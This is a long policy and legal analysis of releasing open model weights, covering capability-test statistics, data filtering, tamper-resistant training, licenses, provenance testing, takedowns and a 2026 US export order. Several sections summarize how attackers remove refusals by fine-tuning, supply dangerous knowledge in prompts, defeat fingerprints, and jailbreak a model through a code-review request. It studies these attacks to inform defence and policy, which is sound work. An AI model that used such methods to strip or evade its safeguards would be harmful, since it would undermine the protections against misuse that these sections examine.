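The candidate is 5.6 points below the threshold, but this is weaker evidence for release than it seems, because 52 questions are a small sample. A different set of similar questions might have given a different score. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.308 and *n* = 52, this gives 12.5 percentage points. The candidate's score on a very large set of similar questions could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 43 percent, which includes the threshold.

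The developer could be reasonably confident that the candidate is below the threshold if it answered no more than 12 of the 52 questions correctly. If the score stayed at 30.8 percent, the developer would need about 260 questions to be as confident. The threshold is also uncertain, because a different group of 12 experts might have done better or worse.

The candidate's lead over the best existing open model is 11.5 points. If the two results were independent, the margin of error on that lead would be about 16.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question would probably narrow this margin, since both answered the same questions. The developer should not treat this uncertainty as proof that the release adds nothing.

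It also has to allow for later methods. OpenAI's extra methods raised hacking scores by at most four points. If later methods added as much, the candidate would score 34.8 percent, less than two points below the threshold.

On this evidence, a cautious developer would keep the weights for now, offer only hosted access and test the candidate on more questions. OpenAI had a stronger case for releasing gpt-oss because it had results from several biology tests, and o3, which did better than gpt-oss on this test, was still below the threshold.

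### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker can fairly easily train a model to stop refusing because the weights still contain the knowledge that the refusals block. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all the data. For others, the researchers first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter worked in two stages:

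1. A program searched each document for a list of terms such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further review.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

This filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage had flagged, between 8 and 10 percent of the total. Many of those documents were harmless, but the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

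The filtered models scored much lower on a test of dangerous biology knowledge, and no better than chance on one version of it. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text to try to teach them the missing material. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of this training, each step being one update to the weights. That was more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after the original training could withstand.

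Even so, the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. The attacker in OpenAI's study could use thousands of times as much computing power. The experiment shows that filtering makes an attack harder, but not that it would stop a well-funded team with the right texts. The models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need more extensive filtering.

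Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well. An attacker could supply the missing knowledge with a textbook or a search tool.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. But none of the models resisted attacks that combined fine-tuning with such prompts. O'Brien and colleagues note that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. A model might still help a novice understand and apply it. Casper and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has directly tested how much a large model's own knowledge of a subject improves its use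 of search results.

The researchers also tried replacing the dangerous knowledge with false information. They had Claude rewrite biology papers to include errors, then added these papers to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous biology test. The researchers suspect that even false biology papers made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing answers.

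OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. Halving the text on a subject may still leave plenty for a model to learn from. Casper and colleagues add that developers reveal too little about their filters to compare them precisely.

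Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole technical field can have a lasting effect, but that removing examples of offensive language or of compliance with harmful requests does not. Hacking may be especially difficult to address this way, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. A developer that filtered out all of this knowledge would make its model less useful to defenders and probably worse at programming.

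### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training changes a model so that harmful fine-tuning works less well. In one common approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make those attacks fail. The aim is to make the safeguards hard to remove while still letting ordinary users adapt the model.

Early results seemed promising. Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023, and Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a method called TAR in 2024. Casper and colleagues say that researchers presenting such defenses have often reported that their methods withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples.

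Tests by other researchers were less favorable. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) later found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning. It also made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues report that the best result in independent tests was resistance to only several hundred fine-tuning steps. They suggest that one weakness is that developers simulate a narrow range of attacks during training, while a real attacker can use a different kind.

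These figures are hard to compare because some researchers count examples and others count steps. If each step uses 16 examples, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, then 10,000 examples amount to 625 steps, so one paper could report that a defense resists "ten thousand examples" and another that it resists "several hundred steps", and both could be right. Neither count measures the money, time and expertise an attack requires, which matter most to an attacker.

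*TamperBench* (2026) aims to make tests of resistance to tampering more consistent. It describes a crisis in the field because researchers use different attacks, assumptions and measures. Its creators tested 21 open models, some with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering, and published their tools so that others could repeat the tests. In May, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reported that simple attacks could defeat current defenses.

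A developer shouldn't use tamper resistance as its main reason for releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. Tamper resistance might still be worth adding if it costs little and doesn't make the model less useful, because it could stop people with limited skill or patience. That benefit disappears if someone more capable removes the safeguard and publishes the modified model.

### What no method can do yet

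Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make harmful changes difficult enough to deter attackers, and they say it is not yet clear whether even this is possible. Some attacks that take thousands of steps may need only minutes and tens of dollars. Obtaining the right training data might be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing power, but nobody knows how much it would slow attackers down.

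No existing safeguard both survives tampering and reliably stops a model from using dangerous information from outside sources. This problem grows as developers build models to search the web and use other tools. Filtering a model's training data will protect less if the model becomes very good at finding and combining information it never learned.

Most researchers study how fine-tuning affects safeguards, but people also merge models, remove parts of them or store their weights less precisely. Any of these changes can weaken safeguards, and researchers have not tested tamper-resistant methods thoroughly against them. No standard set of tests covers all the changes an attacker might combine, so a good result applies only to the kinds of tampering the developer tried.

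Outsiders have no practical way to confirm that a developer of a large model filtered its training data as it claims. In principle, the developer could produce a cryptographic proof that it had excluded certain material, without revealing the data it did use, but for models with billions of weights this currently takes far too much computing power. Independent evaluators can test how much a model knows about a dangerous subject, but a low score doesn't prove that filtering caused it or that an attacker couldn't raise it.

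Developers have also reported little about existing methods. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten popular families of open models released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, although some of these referred to later safety training rather than the original training data. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what an attacker could do by modifying the model. Some of the other developers may have run tests without publishing them, but customers can't rely on unpublished results.

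### The open releases of 2026

The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 before its open release also used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get toward turning each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model, and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. K3 never reached the most serious level, which gives an attacker full control, while the leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws.

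K3's safeguards did not block this work either, so an attacker would gain nothing from removing its refusals for tasks like these. The model's limited skill provided more protection than its safeguards did. Moonshot could have added stronger refusals before the release, but the gpt-oss study suggests a capable attacker would have removed them.

The institutes' scores measure what K3 can already do, but someone could make it more capable with further training. Such training improved gpt-oss's hacking ability only a little, but K3 is much larger and newer, so it may improve more. Finding out would require a worst-case study like OpenAI's.

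The timing would have made such a study difficult. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment only four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights, whereas OpenAI had allowed 14 business days just to act on its reviewers' suggestions. A developer that wants outside tests to influence its decision should wait for the results before setting a release date.

As described earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked closer to the frontier on the tests its developer chose than on those CAISI chose. A developer trying to show that a model is safe to release has the opposite incentive, because a low score on a dangerous skill helps its case. Outside evaluators should therefore choose at least some of the tests and keep the questions secret.

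An overall capability score also doesn't show what a model could do after an attacker modifies it. To judge the release of K3, DeepSeek V4 or Meta's Muse Glimmer, a customer or regulator would need test results for a deliberately modified version, along with the budget and skills the attacker was assumed to have. They would also need to know how far those results were from the developer's danger threshold, and how the best existing open models did on the same tests. If a developer hasn't published this information, a regulator could ask for it or have an independent laboratory run the tests. Anyone can run them after an open release, but by then it is too late for the results to prevent the release.

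## Setting and enforcing the terms of an open-weight license

A developer that publishes its weights can attach a license requiring holders to give credit, pay, or avoid certain uses. To enforce the license, the developer needs a right that a court will recognize and evidence that a particular company is using its model, but it may have neither.

### What the main licenses require

The MIT license, written for software, is under 200 words long. It lets anyone use, copy, change, share and sell the material, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the license text with it. DeepSeek used it for its R1 model in January 2025. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss and Alibaba for Qwen3, grants similar freedoms in more detail. It also grants a license to the developer's patents on the model and requires people who share a changed version to mark the files they changed. Neither license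 restricts what people use the model for. Someone who trains gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests and publishes the result hasn't broken the Apache terms if they include the required notices.

Meta wrote its own license for Llama. The Llama 3.1 version, from July 2024, lets licensees modify the model and use it commercially, but they must follow a policy that bans uses such as planning violence, harassing people, and practicing medicine or law without a license. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs a separate license, which Meta can refuse. Because Meta counts users at the release date, the threshold applies to its largest rivals at that time but not to companies that pass it later. Anyone who shares a derivative model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. MiniMax has nearly the same naming rule for its models.

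Moonshot's license for Kimi K2, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, adds one duty to the MIT text. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface. The Kimi K3 license keeps this duty, with the name changed to "Kimi K3". It also requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. Internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners are exempt.

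The revenue test counts everything the company and its affiliates earn, not just what they earn from K3. Interconnected, a blog on the AI industry, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. On the day of the release, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. Those prices would make sense if the providers were paying Moonshot a share, but the agreements aren't public.

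| License | Main conditions | Can the developer end it? | Derivative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the notice | No term on this | The notice stays with copies |
| Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices, mark changed files | Copyright license is irrevocable; patent license ends if the holder sues over patents in the model | Original terms still cover the original material |
| Llama 3.1 | Use policy, credit, separate license for the largest companies | Yes, after a breach, and the holder must delete the model | A copy of the agreement must go with them |
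| Kimi K2 | Keep the notice; large products give credit | No term on this | Credit duty covers them |
| Kimi K3 | Obey the law; large products give credit; large resellers sign an agreement | No term on this | Both commercial duties cover them |

If the license doesn't mention revocation, a court might let the developer revoke a license it granted for free when the licensee hasn't relied on it. A court would be less likely to allow this if the licensee were a company that had built a product on the model. A licensee that breaks the conditions is in a weaker position, because the license never covered what it did.

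It is harder to say whether these terms bind someone who receives a derivative model. Suppose one company fine-tunes K3 and publishes the result without the license text, and a large cloud company downloads that version and sells access to it. If Moonshot owns a copyright in the weights, the cloud company needs permission to copy them, and Moonshot grants that permission only under its conditions. If there is no copyright, Moonshot has at most a contract with the first company, and the cloud company never agreed to that contract.

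### Whether anyone owns the weights

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that many of these terms may be unenforceable under US law. Open-source licenses can attach conditions to the permission to copy software, and courts enforce those conditions because copying without permission infringes copyright. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, downloaders don't need the developer's permission and lose nothing when the developer withdraws it.

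Their next premise is that weights have no human author. The US Copyright Office requires a person to have had creative control over a work. Developers choose the training data and methods, but software sets the billions of individual numbers. One objection is that courts protect compiled programs, which are also long strings of machine-produced numbers. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas weights don't translate anything a person wrote. A developer would probably attack this premise first, since its staff make thousands of decisions about the data and the training. The developer would still have to show that those decisions determine the weights closely enough to count as authorship.

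Even if weights had a human author, US copyright might not protect them, because it doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation. Henderson and Lemley think weights are functional in this sense because they are instructions for turning inputs into outputs.

A developer could also claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of the training data, but this fallback is weak because developers own little of that data and scraping whatever is available involves too little creative selection. Arguing that the weights contain the training data would also help the authors who are suing AI companies for copying their books. Copyright probably does protect the code that runs the model, but anyone who has the weights can run them with other software.

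That leaves contract law. People who download Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept the terms, and most American courts would treat this as a contract. But it binds only the person who clicked, and others regularly upload the same weights elsewhere with the terms changed or missing.

Federal copyright law may override even a valid contract. The doctrine of preemption stops people from using state law to recreate a right that Congress chose not to grant. Courts disagree about how far it goes. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced terms that came with a database of phone listings, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties while copyright binds everyone. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics Genius didn't own. In 2024 a California judge, William Alsup, dismissed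 similar claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that collected public posts.

On this reasoning, terms against building a rival model are the weakest, because they restrict copying and competition. Terms against harmful use are more likely to be upheld, since they concern what people do with the model. The developer's safety terms may therefore be legally stronger than its commercial ones, but they are harder to enforce in practice because the people who break them are often anonymous.

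Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even where violations were obvious. Licenses for open image models have long banned fake sexual images of real people, for example, and people make them anyway. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly than rely on private terms.

### Replies and recent rulings

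Not all courts have accepted the preemption argument. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, a federal court in California held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's contract and tort claims against Anthropic for collecting its users' posts. The ruling let the claims, filed in June 2025, go ahead in state court without deciding whether Reddit should win. AI companies are poorly placed to argue against preemption, because a company that collects other people's data benefits when courts refuse to enforce website terms. A strong precedent against distillers could later be used against the developer that won it.

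Negotiated contracts are safer for the developer than posted terms. Judge Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a deal between two sophisticated companies. Most of Henderson and Lemley's argument would therefore not apply to a license with a named partner, like Microsoft's with OpenAI. Moonshot uses this difference in its K3 license by requiring large resellers to sign a separate agreement. If they sign rather than take the risk of refusing, Moonshot can sue them for breach of an ordinary contract, and it may never find out whether a court would enforce the public license.

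Trade-secret law can protect weights that have no copyright, but only while they stay secret. It therefore suits hosted models and licensed copies, but doesn't help with weights the developer has published. A guide on Mondaq recommends considering trade-secret protection where patents and copyright may fail, and warns that even filing for either can make the material public. Lawyers are also discussing whether trade-secret law could cover distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains the theory that it could, but US law expressly allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully.

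In China, unfair-competition law has protected a model that copyright did not. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, in a dispute over a model that turns photographs into comic-style pictures. MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025) reports that a rival had put the model's architecture and parameters into its own camera app. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains that the court rejected copyright protection but found that the rival had violated Douyin's competitive interest. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) calls it the first such ruling in China. Douyin had not published its model, however, so a Chinese developer that openly releases its weights would have to argue that breaking the license is unfair in the same way.

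European courts have considered a different question, whether model weights can infringe copyright in the works used to train them. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that a model can be an "article" under copyright law, but that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it doesn't store Getty's pictures (summarized by Mondaq and by CMS, a law firm). The court allowed Getty to appeal, and Tobitt (2025) quotes a judge's remark that the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications". The Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result on different facts in a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI. Because simple prompts produced song lyrics, the court inferred that the lyrics are "reproducibly included in the models" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases*, 2026). GEMA has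 also sued Suno, a music generator. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) treats the Munich court's preliminary ruling of 31 July 2026 in that case as a reason for developers to check the weights file itself for copyright risk.

None of these European rulings gives the developer a copyright in its weights. A songwriter whose lyrics a model has memorized might be able to demand that a German host remove the file, even if the developer could not. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights would also bear some of the risk of such claims, because Moonshot's license, like MIT, disclaims any promise that the model doesn't infringe other people's rights.

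### Kimi K2.5 inside Cursor

Anysphere, which makes the AI coding program Cursor, launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 and presented it as its own new model. The launch post described the model's coding ability as "frontier-level" and gave a price, but eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that the post did not mention that Anysphere had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

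A developer found out within hours, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about software. The developer noticed a model name in the address that Cursor's software used. A customer raised it on Cursor's forum, in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, and quoted the license, which had the same display rule as K2's. Anysphere had announced annual revenue of over $1 billion the previous November, or about $83 million a month, so Cursor was well above the $20 million threshold.

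Vibecode HQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's. He publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the license or paying fees. He later deleted the post, and Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor, calling this "the open model ecosystem we love to support". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks under an authorized commercial partnership. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Anysphere, admitted that leaving Kimi out of the launch post "was a miss".

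The dispute ended without a lawsuit. Moonshot received credit in public statements and press reports, but not in the interface, where the license requires it. The public license had no exception for a partner's customers, so a private agreement with Fireworks may have replaced the display rule. Four months later, Moonshot included such an exception in the K3 license. Under the K3 terms, Anysphere could build its editor on the weights without the separate agreement that resellers need, because the editor is a finished product rather than a service that sells access to the model. It would still have to display the name unless it used the model through a certified partner.

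Embarrassment probably had more effect here than the threat of a lawsuit. Anysphere sells to programmers, who care about credit and noticed quickly. A company whose customers never look at network addresses could have kept the secret much longer.

### Recognizing a derivative model

Du's tokenizer test was good evidence but not proof, because a developer can copy a tokenizer without copying the weights. Researchers have developed stronger tests, which differ mainly in how much access to the suspect model they need.

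If the suspect model's weights are available, the developer can compare them with its own. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, describe a test that relies on training starting from random numbers. Many units within a layer can swap places without changing what the model does, so the units of two models that started separately would line up only by chance. The test compares the two models, then repeatedly shuffles the units of one and compares again. If the original order matches far better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the models almost certainly share an origin. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open models, the test identified every related pair, including those with heavily fine-tuned models.

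A copier can defeat this version by shuffling the units before release. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches corresponding units in the two models. It still works after shuffling or the retraining of individual layers, and it could trace how Meta had cut down Llama 3.1 8B to initialize a smaller model. It also distinguishes derivatives from distilled models, whose weights start from their own random numbers.

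Rougher comparisons can lead to accusations without providing enough evidence to settle them. In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed, based on patterns in the weights, that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied that it had made the model by further training another company's model. A single similarity score is weak evidence of derivation unless the accuser also shows how often unrelated models score as high.

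Composer 2 was available only as a service, so Moonshot could examine only its behavior. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts to a suspected derivative and its suspected original, counts how often the two models choose the same next token, and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test caught 80 to 90 percent of the true derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct. The models had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi has.

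Those accuracy figures would fall if a developer searched a whole library of models. Suppose 100 of 10,000 hosted models derive from the developer's model, and the test correctly flags 85 of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, or 198 models. Only 85 of the 283 flagged models, or 30 percent, would be real derivatives. A developer should therefore use a behavioral test to choose suspects, then look for better evidence before accusing anyone.

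The order of the training data can supply that evidence. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether a suspect model's memorization follows the random order in which the developer arranged its training data. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models they tested, the probability of so close a match by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The developer needs its training records, and the test works best if the service running the suspect model reveals the probability the model assigns to a given text, which many services don't.

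A developer can also plant fingerprints before release by training the model to give unusual answers to secret prompts. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B without making it noticeably worse, and many survived ordinary fine-tuning. Having so many lets the developer reveal some in a dispute and keep the rest secret. But later the same year, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* by Nasery, Contente and colleagues reported attacks that completely defeated ten fingerprinting schemes while leaving the models useful. Someone who runs a stolen model as a service can filter suspicious prompts or change odd answers, so fingerprints are most likely to catch a company that didn't expect anyone to check. They also can't identify which downloader misused the model, since everyone received the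 same fingerprints.

### Attempts to withdraw published weights

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies or helped people download them. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the notices.

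Contesting a notice is effective because, under the US takedown law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, it can force the copyright owner to sue to keep the material down. A host that receives a complaint usually removes the material to avoid liability. If the uploader formally objects, the host can restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. If Meta had sued, it would have had to prove that it owned a copyright in the weights. A developer with a doubtful copyright can get a file taken down for a couple of weeks, but it may have to risk a ruling that it has no copyright to keep the file down for longer.

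The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after two attempts to remove it. Runway, one of the companies behind it, published the weights on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing, asked Hugging Face to take them down and then withdrew the request. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in the dataset used to train the model and recommended that sites stop distributing versions without safeguards. Runway itself deleted the page in August 2024 without giving a reason, and nobody outside the company knows whether the Stanford findings influenced the decision.

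When Runway deleted the model's page, programs that fetched the model from there stopped working, and users soon pointed them to another copy on Hugging Face. The license was irrevocable and allowed redistribution, so people could keep using and sharing the model after the deletion.

A developer that wants to withdraw a model for safety reasons should act early and explain why. Hosts and responsible companies might remove their copies after a specific warning, even without a legal duty to do so, but an unexplained deletion by the developer gives them no reason to.

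### What a hosting site can do

Besides removing files, a hosting site can suspend an uploader. It can also require people to log in and accept the license before downloading, which helps the developer prove that a contract was formed and leaves a record of who downloaded the file. When uploaders state which model they started from, the site can find the derivatives and notify their owners. The site has no power over copies elsewhere and can't easily recognize a derivative whose uploader hides its origin.

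Takedowns work better against large models, as NTIA observed, and few casual users will keep a spare copy of Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file. But the seven providers that offered K3 on its first day already had the weights, and Moonshot would have had to persuade each one separately.

Most of this depends on Hugging Face, which hosts about three million models. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion, by far Nvidia's largest acquisition, according to The Next Web (2026). In its announcement, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* lists more specific commitments: developers can choose their own cloud and won't have to use Nvidia's chips to build or deploy through the site, and the site will support open models "from every model builder". The founders and the brand are to stay.

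*Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* (Fierce Network) quotes Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano as saying the company is "incentivized and motivated to keep this open and neutral". Fortune (2026) describes a debate over whether Nvidia will still steer developers toward its own hardware. It could do so without breaking that promise, for example by making models easier to set up on its chips.

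Nvidia's interest in selling chips also matters to a developer seeking a takedown, because Nvidia gains when popular open models stay available. Nvidia also publishes more than 500 models on Hugging Face and would sometimes be judging complaints about competitors' files. A developer can't tell from promises of openness how quickly Hugging Face would act on a warning about a dangerous model, or who would decide if the uploader objected. Written rules on both, with an outside reviewer for disputes involving Nvidia's or its rivals' models, would be easier to hold the company to than a general promise of neutrality.

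## Meeting the law on weights that leave the developer

A license binds only the people who accept it, and courts may not enforce it even against them. Public law also binds people who hold the weights but never accepted a license. But it can't restore the powers a developer gave up when it handed over the weights, so a legal duty works only if it falls on someone who can still carry it out.

Some duties stay with the original developer wherever the weights go, because nobody else knows what data it used or what its tests found. Whoever runs a model takes on the duties related to its use, and anyone who modifies it is responsible for their own changes. Once copies are public, nobody can withdraw them all or check who is using them. The table's entries are deduced from who has the information and machines needed for each duty, and individual laws may divide the duties differently.

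| Duty | A partner runs a licensed copy | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Developer | Developer |
| Document how it was trained | Developer | Developer |
| Test and document later changes | Whoever makes them | Whoever makes them |
| Refuse prohibited users | Partner | Each host, for its own service; nobody, for private copies |
| Report serious incidents | Partner, or the developer if the partner tells it | Developer, for incidents it hears about |
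| Replace a faulty version | Partner, once the developer supplies a new one | Each holder, if it chooses to |
| Withdraw every copy | Partner | Nobody |

### The June 2026 export directive

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent it a letter on 12 June ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

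Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information came from an Amazon researcher and reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

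Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government did not publish its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger.

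Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. BIS has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered foreigners everywhere. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed it, and said the rules did not require them to. Duncan (2026) reports that on 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration why it had sent the letter and whether other companies should expect the same.

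Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Commerce dropped the license requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but RANE (2026) reports that some routine coding and debugging tasks would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions for the time being.

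### Whether hosted access is an export

The letter depended on an unsettled reading of the law. Export rules were written for things that cross a border, and a customer who sends Claude a prompt receives only an answer. The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. Commerce's order could apply to foreigners in the United States only if letting them use the model counted as releasing it.

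Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable probably doesn't count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable users never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

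Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's capabilities through distillation, as Anthropic has often warned. The essay's reply is that the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible. The analogy is good but imperfect, since distillers have worked with millions of exchanges and distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering.

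The provisions cited in the letter also did not fit the order well. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered nearly all foreigners. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different basis, that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build controlled items. But the letter named the models, not particular answers.

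The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials" that the government may not restrict under its sanctions powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not decide the question until the next such order.

The law is much clearer about the weights themselves. According to the Harvard essay, giving someone access to weights probably counts as a release of technology, because weights and architecture together are the whole working model. A developer therefore has more reason to expect an export license requirement if it sends a licensed copy to a partner's data center abroad, or lets the partner's foreign engineers open the file, than if it sells the model's answers.

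### What an order can reach

The June letter, a single message to one company, was enough to take both hosted models offline worldwide within hours. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, access returned after 18 days. The shutdown also cut off American customers, whom the order didn't cover.

Suppose Commerce had sent the same letter to OpenAI about gpt-oss. OpenAI could have deleted its download page, and similar letters could have stopped Hugging Face and American hosting companies from offering the model. But none of this would have affected copies already on a server in Shenzhen or a laptop in Ohio. An order can stop a partner from using a licensed copy if the government has authority over that partner, as it does over Microsoft.

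The order also made open weights more attractive. A commentary in Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust among foreign users and notes that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

Developers can avoid American export controls on model weights by publishing them. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control, numbered 4E091, on the weights of advanced closed models. It required a license for exports worldwide and covered models trained abroad on American chips. But CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that it did not apply to weights the developer had published. Under this rule a developer might need permission to license its weights to one carefully chosen foreign partner, but not to release them to the whole world. Even if requiring a license for an already public file would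 be pointless, that doesn't explain why a developer should be free to publish its weights without a review.

Sources disagree about whether that control still exists. The Harvard essay describes it as rescinded in May 2025. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* (July 2026) says BIS announced it would stop enforcing the rule but never removed the text. The second account is better supported, because Commerce's regulatory plan promised a replacement that "will formally rescind" the old framework. Until that happens, BIS could resume enforcement without a new rulemaking, and a developer licensing weights to a foreign partner should plan for that.

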